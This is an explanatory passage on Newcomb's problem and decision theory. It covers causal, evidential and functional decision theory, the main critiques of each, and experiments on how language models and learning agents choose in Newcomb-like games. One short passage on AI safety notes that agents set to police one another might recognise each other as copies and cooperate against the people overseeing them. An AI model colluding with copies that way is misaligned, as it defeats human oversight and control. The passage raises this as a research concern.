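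Even complete knowledge of one's motives may not be enough. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a version of the prisoner's dilemma, due to Bas van Fraassen, in which each prisoner might decide to confess but slip and stay silent, and their tendencies to slip are correlated. If the other brother slips with probability 0.9 when you do and 0.01 when you don't, then with the prison terms from Nozick's case of the two brothers, staying silent goes with an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 years and confessing with 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so V is again higher for silence. A slip does not come from beliefs and desires, so knowing them cannot remove the correlation. Huttegger, whose own attempt at reconciliation models deliberation step by step, similarly finds that the theories still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective in acting.

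### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers who accept that their view conflicts with causal decision theory can argue that two-boxing is not the smarter choice, because it leaves people poorer on average. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, people who take one box average $950,000 and people who take both average $51,000.

Lewis replied that he was never offered the million. By the time a two-boxer chooses, the opaque box is almost certainly empty, so she takes the $1,000, which is the most she can get. Gibbard and Harper wrote that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers, but not because they fly business class. The comparison is fair about causation, but it leaves out that someone who decides to take one box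 has reason to expect to find herself wealthy, while an economy passenger who upgrades does not, and one-boxers care about this difference.

The same textbook gives two arguments against one-boxing. In the first, suppose a friend can see into the box and wants you to have as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whatever she sees, so you know her better-informed advice without hearing it. In the second, the predictor threatens to show you the contents unless you pay 100,000. Once you had seen them, taking both boxes would have the higher V whatever they were, and two-boxers average 51,000. If you pay, you can take one box unseen, for an average of 850,000 after the fee. A follower of EDT should therefore pay a large sum to avoid learning something relevant to her decision.

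Lewis asked whether one-boxers must agree that a predictor could reward irrationality, and decided that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave the million for people she expects to make whichever choice is irrational by the standard of V. If that choice were one-boxing, taking one box would be strong evidence of a million, so it would be rational by that standard after all. The same reasoning applies if the choice is two-boxing. Nor could the choices tie, because she would then never leave a million and two-boxing would be better by $1,000. No such predictor is therefore possible. By the one-boxer's standard, a rational person cannot knowingly face a problem that enriches only the irrational, so one-boxers can consistently refuse Lewis's excuse. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* also argues that the wealth of one-boxers does not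 settle whether CDT is right.

*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to settle the dispute by examining the two-boxer's aim. It argues that once she expects to take both boxes, she can justify doing so only by the aim of getting more than she would if she took one, and that this aim is not intelligible. Two-boxers will find it intelligible, since it is the ordinary wish to leave with $1,000 rather than nothing.

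Causal theorists can concede part of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor examines you, because the disposition influences the prediction. Taking only one box later would still be irrational.

### Egan's button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan argued against CDT using the kind of case that had been used against EDT. A man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not at the cost of his own life. He is fairly sure that he is not a psychopath and that hardly anyone but a psychopath would press the button.

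Suppose the agent assigns 0 to not pressing, 10 to pressing if he is not a psychopath, and −90 to pressing if he is. If s is his probability of being a psychopath, then U(press) = 10 × (1 − s) − 90 × s = 10 − 100s, so CDT favours pressing whenever s is below 0.1. Suppose also that the probability that he is a psychopath is 0.91 given that he presses and 0.01 given that he does not, and that he starts out 5% likely to press. Then s = 0.05 × 0.91 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.055, so U(press) = 4.5 and he should press according to CDT. V(press) uses the probability conditional on pressing, so it is 10 − 100 × 0.91 = −81, which fits Egan's judgement that pressing would be a terrible idea.

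The usual defence is that the man has stopped deliberating too soon. Huttegger reports that James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, holds that a rational agent decides only after using all the available information, including information about the agent's own current inclinations. If p is the man's current probability of pressing, then s = 0.01 + 0.9p, and U(press) = 9 − 90p. At p = 0.5, pressing is worth −36, so he becomes less inclined to press. When p falls below 0.1, pressing becomes attractive again. His deliberation settles at p = 0.1, where both options are worth 0.

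Under CDT, he is then no longer required to press, but he isn't required to refrain either, and anyone who shares Egan's intuition will think he clearly should refrain. Ahmed, in *Smokers and psychos* (2010), argues that Egan's cases refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem already does. But a two-boxer could decide that CDT mishandles the button and still take both boxes, because taking both stays $1,000 better however the agent revises her beliefs about the contents, while the value of pressing the button changes with every revision.

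### Surveys of philosophers and readers

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. In 2020 the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%. Among those who picked a side, the two-box share fell from about 60% to about 56%. In a Guardian readers' poll, 53.5% of 31,854 votes were for one box.

The surveys show that decades of argument have not produced a consensus among philosophers. They do not show that philosophers changed their minds between the two PhilPapers surveys, since the respondents were not the same people. Guardian readers chose whether to take part, so the number of votes does not make that result representative. The surveys also cannot show why people choose as they do. Someone who votes for one box might accept EDT, or might, like Schmidtz and Wright, take both boxes if she could rule out any influence on the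 contents.

### When one-boxing is right: two analyses from 2026

Two papers from 2026 explore when one-boxing is right even if only causal influence counts. Neal considers a predictor who simulates the participant's thoughts. Suppose you think it 50% likely that you are the simulation, and you care about what the real participant receives. Choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the million if you are the simulation and costs you $1,000 if you are the real participant, so CDT favours one box by a wide margin. Neal also shows that choosing at random may be best if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations. He does not extend the one-box conclusion to the prisoner's dilemma or to voting in a large election. He thinks CDT correctly favours not cooperating in the first case and, setting aside most people's actual motives, not voting in the second.

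Sjölander, in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), asks which theory a policy-maker should teach to make people as well off as possible on average. Suppose the small prize is x, the large prize is z, and teaching people CDT instead of EDT raises by Δ the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. People taught CDT gain x by taking both boxes but lose zΔ on average because the predictor leaves the second box empty more often. Teaching CDT is therefore better if Δ < x/z. For the usual prizes, x/z is one in a thousand.

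If the predictor relies only on facts such as age, sex and education, teaching people a different theory does not change the predictions, so Δ is zero and people taught CDT end up $1,000 richer. A predictor who can read eye movements or brain activity may detect the effects of the theory. If Δ is 1, people taught EDT end up $999,000 richer, and even a Δ of 0.01 puts them $9,000 ahead.

Sjölander's result concerns which theory to instil, and a two-boxer can accept it while insisting that taking both boxes is still the better act once their contents are fixed. But it identifies a difference between Newcomb's problem and Nozick's disease example. Teaching someone a different decision theory could change what a sufficiently perceptive predictor puts in the box, but it could not change who the man's father was, so in the disease example Δ is zero and he should go to graduate school.

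## Newcomb's problem in theories of artificial agents

Sjölander's most accurate predictor needs a way to detect how a person makes decisions. This is much easier if the chooser is a computer program. Anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can run it on the input the original will receive and see what the original will do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives this as a reason for AI researchers to care about decision theory. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

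They also give a safety reason. Some proposals for controlling AI have several agents police one another, on the assumption that each will find it best not to cooperate with the rest. But agents that recognise one another as copies might cooperate anyway, against the people overseeing them.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin in another room. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) defects, since her act cannot affect her twin's. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each.

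Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed timeless decision theory in 2009 and wrote it up in 2010. An agent following it treats her choice as the output of an abstract computation and asks what would happen if that computation had a different output. In a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who runs the same computation, she supposes that the twin's choice would be different too, so she cooperates. She still updates her beliefs on what she observes before choosing, as followers of causal and evidential decision theory do.

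In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, the agent doesn't update her probabilities on what she observes. She uses the probabilities she started with to pick the response to each observation that does best across all the situations she might have faced. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only for people who would leave the $1,000 in the first on seeing the million. Causal and evidential decision theory both tell someone who sees the million to take both boxes, because she gets $1,000 more that way. Updateless decision theory tells her to leave the $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, people disposed to do that average $990,010, assuming they take both boxes when the second is empty, while people disposed to take both whatever they see average $11,000.

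A later version of Dai's theory chooses a whole policy, a plan covering every possible observation, instead of choosing each response separately. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a case where this matters. A thousand agents are identical except for their serial numbers. Any of them can pay $1 to volunteer, and if at least one does, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1 million. If each agent considers only what to do given its own number, probably nobody volunteers. If they all compute the best policy and break ties the same way, they settle on the same volunteer and the other 999 get the money.

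*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) restated these ideas as a single rule that philosophers could compare directly with CDT and EDT. Functional decision theory (FDT) is updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses policies, but they use single acts in most of their examples.

### The rule, and the boxes at 99%

Yudkowsky and Soares use a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as arrows in a graph. The expression do(X = x) means setting X to x, recalculating everything downstream of X, and leaving the rest alone. Let A be the agent's act, o her observations, and F(o) the output of her decision procedure when it receives o. E[u | …] is expected utility under the condition after the bar. Each theory selects the act a with the highest value of one of these quantities:

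EDT: E[u | A = a, o]

CDT: E[u | do(A = a), o]

FDT: E[u | do(F(o) = a)]

FDT therefore tells the agent to choose the output that would be best for this procedure to give on this input. The observation o determines which output she is choosing, but she does not use it to rule out situations she might have been in.

In Newcomb's problem, F has one arrow to the act, A, and another to the prediction, because the predictor has a model of the agent's procedure. Setting F to "one box" makes the agent take one box and makes the million 99% likely to be there, for an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Setting F to "both boxes" gives an average of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. CDT sets only A, which has no arrow to the prediction, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more, as before.

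An agent who follows this reasoning will soon be nearly certain that the million is there, but she will still take only one box. When she considers taking both, she supposes that her procedure has a different output, in which case the predictor's model of it would have had that output too. She does not need to believe in backward causation to reason this way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the procedure and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither sends the other a signal, yet it makes little sense to imagine one of them working properly and showing a different sum.

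This gives FDT its own version of dominance. Two-boxing is better in every state if the prediction is held fixed while the choice varies, but not if everything that depends on the decision procedure varies with the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance cannot settle which theory is right, because the theories differ on what to hold fixed. This removes an argument for CDT without providing one for FDT. They argue for FDT on the grounds that agents who follow it end up with more utility.

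### The gene does not model the decision

Nozick asked one-boxers why they would follow dominance in cases like the disease but not with the boxes. Under FDT, the difference is that the man's decision procedure had no part in determining who his father was, so setting its output to "graduate school" or "baseball" doesn't change the probability that S is his father. With the utilities used earlier, graduate school is therefore better by 5 whatever that probability is. The gene affects the decision but contains no model of it, whereas the predictor uses such a model to fill the box.

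Yudkowsky had argued in 2010 that even a causal decision theorist should distinguish Newcomb's problem from one in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. She would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the prediction, but she would refuse a commitment not to smoke, because it would deprive her of a pleasure without making her healthier. A two-boxer can accept this, just as she can accept the similar point about dispositions formed before the prediction, and still take both boxes if she has made no such commitment.

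To block the tickle defence, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the agent in the smoking example cannot tell which desires she has. They admit that this is contrived, and add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation would disappear. They recommend abandoning the example.

Their replacement involves a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends you a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. Once you have the letter, paying proves that you have no termites, so a follower of EDT pays, even if she knows her own motives perfectly. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If the probability of termites is t, someone disposed to pay expects to lose $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t),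 while someone disposed to refuse expects to lose only $1,000,000t. FDT and CDT both say to refuse. FDT does not favour good news just because a predictor is involved, and here only the letter, not the termites, depends on a prediction of your decision.

Nozick's two brothers, where he expected even one-boxers to recommend confessing, are a harder case. If the gene gives both brothers the same way of reasoning, they are close to the psychological twins, and FDT recommends silence. If it only makes each of them more likely to confess, their choices are correlated without depending on a shared procedure, and FDT recommends confessing. FDT answers Nozick's challenge for the disease, but he does not describe the gene precisely enough to tell whether FDT agrees with his verdict on the brothers.

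### Which predictors count?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting a choice do not involve anything like the agent's decision procedure. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats the link between nationality and choice as only a correlation, so it recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing does not seem to depend on how the predictor works.

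This is less damaging if the method of prediction should matter. It matters in both Neal's and Sjölander's accounts, and it mattered to Nozick, who exempted predictors who see the future. But a one-boxer cannot use FDT to answer Nozick if she would also take one box against the predictor who knows only her nationality.

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction. Suppose a lesion causes people to take one box and also, by some physical process, causes money to be in that box. Under FDT, people should take both boxes. Now suppose the lesion affects the money through another agent, who looks at the lesion and fills the box accordingly. This agent's understanding could range from almost none to a full model of the chooser. Somewhere in that range, FDT must switch to recommending one box, though nothing important seems to change there.

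There may be no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same in both places, but the same thing in different notation if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours. The physical facts are the same either way, so FDT's advice could depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* responds by declining to define sameness of algorithms and working with what predictors actually do. That may be good enough for a program facing a literal copy of itself, where nobody disputes the interpretation, but it doesn't settle the intermediate cases.

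### Choosing a known loss

MacAskill's best-known example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now dead, simulated you and put the bomb on the left only if the simulation took the right box. She left a note explaining that she had predicted you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect future predictions.

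FDT recommends going left, despite the bomb. If your procedure's output were "left", the simulation would almost certainly have gone left too, and there would be no bomb. A disposition to go left kills you with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, and a disposition to go right costs $100 every time, so going left has the better average unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill holds that someone who is certain what each act will bring should choose the best result. He holds that any plausible decision theory must respect this.

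Soares answered a related charge, about a different predictor puzzle, in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). He argued that calling one response better than another requires a view of what would follow from each, and that critics who say FDT chooses the worse response are relying on CDT's view. This is a fair point when the boxes are closed, but it is much harder to accept when a bomb is in plain sight, because anyone looking would report seeing what the critic describes.

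Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same complaint using a case of blackmail. You can avoid ruin by paying $1 once, and FDT tells you not to pay because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, but grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He is more interested in the claim that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT. They do on average, if avoiding blackmail counts as part of their success, but followers of CDT do better among people already facing a blackmailer.

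FDT's defenders choose the first measure, and an engineer designing an agent for a lifetime of decisions might well agree with them. Schwarz gives an example where FDT seems to fail even by that standard. Having children would make you miserable, but your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If people who followed FDT didn't have children, you might not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT you should have children, and its followers lead worse lives than followers of CDT. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT but cares about others and is too proud to give in to threats. It would cooperate with its twin and refuse to pay blackmail, but it would still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

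### Supposing that a program gives another output

FDT's formula requires the agent to suppose, in turn, that F(o) equals each possible act. But F is a mathematical function with only one output for a given input, so all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false, just as 6288 + 1048 = 3159 is. A conditional about what would follow from such a false supposition is called a logical counterfactual.

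Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of these conditionals. Their rule works if someone supplies a graph showing what depends on the output, but they cannot say in general how to construct one. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, likewise say that fully specifying FDT requires a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless describe the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people can usually tell how someone predicting them would respond to a change in their plans.

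Schwarz thinks the comparison with mathematicians counts against FDT. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty and would also hold a million dollars.

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (October 2026), Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata, argues that the problem is philosophical as well as hard. She herself goes further, holding that the problem is not well posed, that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist, and that FDT is therefore ill-defined. She considers formal theories such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If a program halts with a certain output, such a theory can prove that it does. Assuming some other output then produces a contradiction, from which everything follows in ordinary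 logic. The theory therefore cannot single out "the predictor would have left the box empty" as the consequence the agent should consider.

An agent who is still deliberating has not yet proved what she will do, so she may be able to treat her output as an open question, like the mathematician's conjecture. But her ignorance gives only probabilities for the possible outputs, and doesn't determine what would change if the output were different, which FDT's graph is supposed to show. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the missing operation directly.

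The problem may be avoidable for Newcomb's boxes. Schwarz asks why the agent should not just suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. MacDermott and colleagues take a similar approach, using graphs with a separate variable for the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule physically influences both the prediction and the act, so an agent who chooses the best rule takes one box without supposing anything impossible. Their approach still needs logical dependence for the twins, because physically changing one twin's rule would not change the other's. If this is right, Taylor's argument threatens FDT's general formula and its verdict on the twins, but not the difference between a predictor and a gene. It remains disputed whether someone standing in front of the boxes should choose an act or a rule.

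### What language models say and how they play

Some of these questions can now be tested experimentally, because many agents run on the same few large language models. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some have an agreed answer and test whether a model can reason about such cases, while others elicit its views on points that decision theorists dispute. The team found that more capable models expressed views more favourable to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

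These results concern models' statements, whereas Kundu and colleagues tested nine models' choices in a game. In the main experiment, each model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten trials for each decision. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When told the similarity, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels. GPT-4o chose erratically throughout.

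The researchers also had another model classify the reasons the players gave. Most players reasoned from their own payoff and hardly mentioned the common good. Appeals to the idea that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as similarity increased, reaching as much as 96%. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not control, which fits its constant defection.

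Many models interpreted the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did. This doesn't specify what the other player does otherwise, which can change the decision. With the prison terms of Nozick's two brothers, and a probability b that your brother makes the same choice as you, staying silent gets you an average of 12 − 10b years. If he otherwise confesses whatever you do, confessing gets you 10 years, and silence is better when b is above 0.2. If he otherwise does the opposite of what you do, confessing gets you an average of 10b years, and silence is better when b is above 0.6. Most of the models made the first assumption, and a few made the second.

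Other results suggest that this reasoning does not fully explain the choices. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the same information was presented as a measure of difference. An agent following EDT or FDT should care whether the score carries information about the other player's choice, so a model that cooperates in response to meaningless scores is not reliably following either theory, whatever reasons it gives.

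### Learning against a predictor

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error using rewards, usually assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not its policy. A predictor breaks this assumption because it responds to the policy. Suppose a learner usually takes only the second box, so the predictor puts $1,000,000 in it. When the learner occasionally takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000 and learns to prefer two-boxing. As its policy shifts, the predictor stops filling the second box, but two-boxing still pays $1,000 more than one-boxing on any given trial.

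*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that learners which estimate the value of each action can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who expects to follow it. Two-boxing is the ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem, so these learners can't settle on one-boxing, which earns the most.

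Aryal and colleagues built a small learning agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose models cannot fully describe the world. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it keeps them as a set and judges each policy by its worst result across the set. Under each hypothesis, a policy has the value λE[f] + b, where f is the return over a whole history, λ is a weight, and b is an offset. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their expected return to b instead of discarding it, so it still takes account of situations it now knows it is not in, much as an updateless agent does.

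The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, including Newcomb's. There it found the strategy with the highest reward and outperformed the classical agents in Aryal and colleagues' comparison. The experiment shows that a learner can evaluate policies in this way and earn more by doing so. But like Sjölander's comparison, the experiment scores a policy by its followers' average earnings, so it cannot settle the dispute with two-boxers.
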